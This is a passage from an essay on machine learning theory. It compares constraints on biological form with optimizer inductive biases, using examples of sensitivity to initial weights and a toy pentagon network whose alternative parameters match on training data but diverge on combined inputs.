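Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, found that training was extremely sensitive to the starting weights. In a network with two hidden units, they measured how often a small change to those weights led to a different kind of solution. Halving that chance required making the change nearly 6,000 times smaller. In a larger image network, making the change ten billion times smaller had no measurable effect. They counted 1,772 different outcomes in one set of runs, based on which units had vanished. Many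 of these outcomes may differ only in how we number the units, but the functions the networks learned were similarly unpredictable.

### Different forms with equal performance

Amundson argued that a constraint on form need not make an organism less well adapted. The counterpart in training would be a bias that changes a network without changing its performance. The trivial case of such a change is renumbering a layer's hidden units, one of the symmetries that Bo Zhao (2025) surveys in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

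The pentagon is a better example. In its standard version, the arrow for the neglected sixth input has zero length. Suppose instead that this arrow has a length of 0.2 and points the same way as the arrow for input 1, and that the sixth output has a bias (a constant added before the ReLU) of −0.3. In training, the network receives only one input at a time. With the values that Chen, Lau and colleagues give for the pentagon, the two versions produce identical outputs for every such input. They therefore have the same training loss and would have the same test loss on any number of further examples of this kind.

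The standard and altered versions differ if inputs 1 and 6 are both fully on. Input 1 should be reconstructed as 1, but the standard version gives 1.09 and the altered version gives 1.32. If the extra arrow pointed about 112 degrees away from the arrow for input 1, the reconstruction would be almost exactly 1. The same kind of leftover structure can therefore be harmless, harmful or helpful, depending on the data the network receives and the direction of the arrow. Similarly, a constraint on an animal's form may begin to limit its adaptation only when the climate changes.

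Realistic networks seldom perform exactly equally well, but they can come close. When Zhang and colleagues varied how strongly the optimizer rescales each weight's step, their image network's accuracy changed little at one of the learning rates, but different images became the hard ones. Vasudeva and colleagues' networks also reached almost the same accuracy using different features. Equal test scores are therefore weak evidence that two optimizers have the same bias.

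Finding a bias does not show that it is harmful. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes the general point that whether an inductive bias helps depends on the true answers and the task. To call an optimizer's bias harmful, researchers need to specify the data on which they will judge the network and show that another solution with the same training loss does better on that data. In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment, for example, SGD's preference for prominent features helped or hurt depending on the misleading pixel's brightness.
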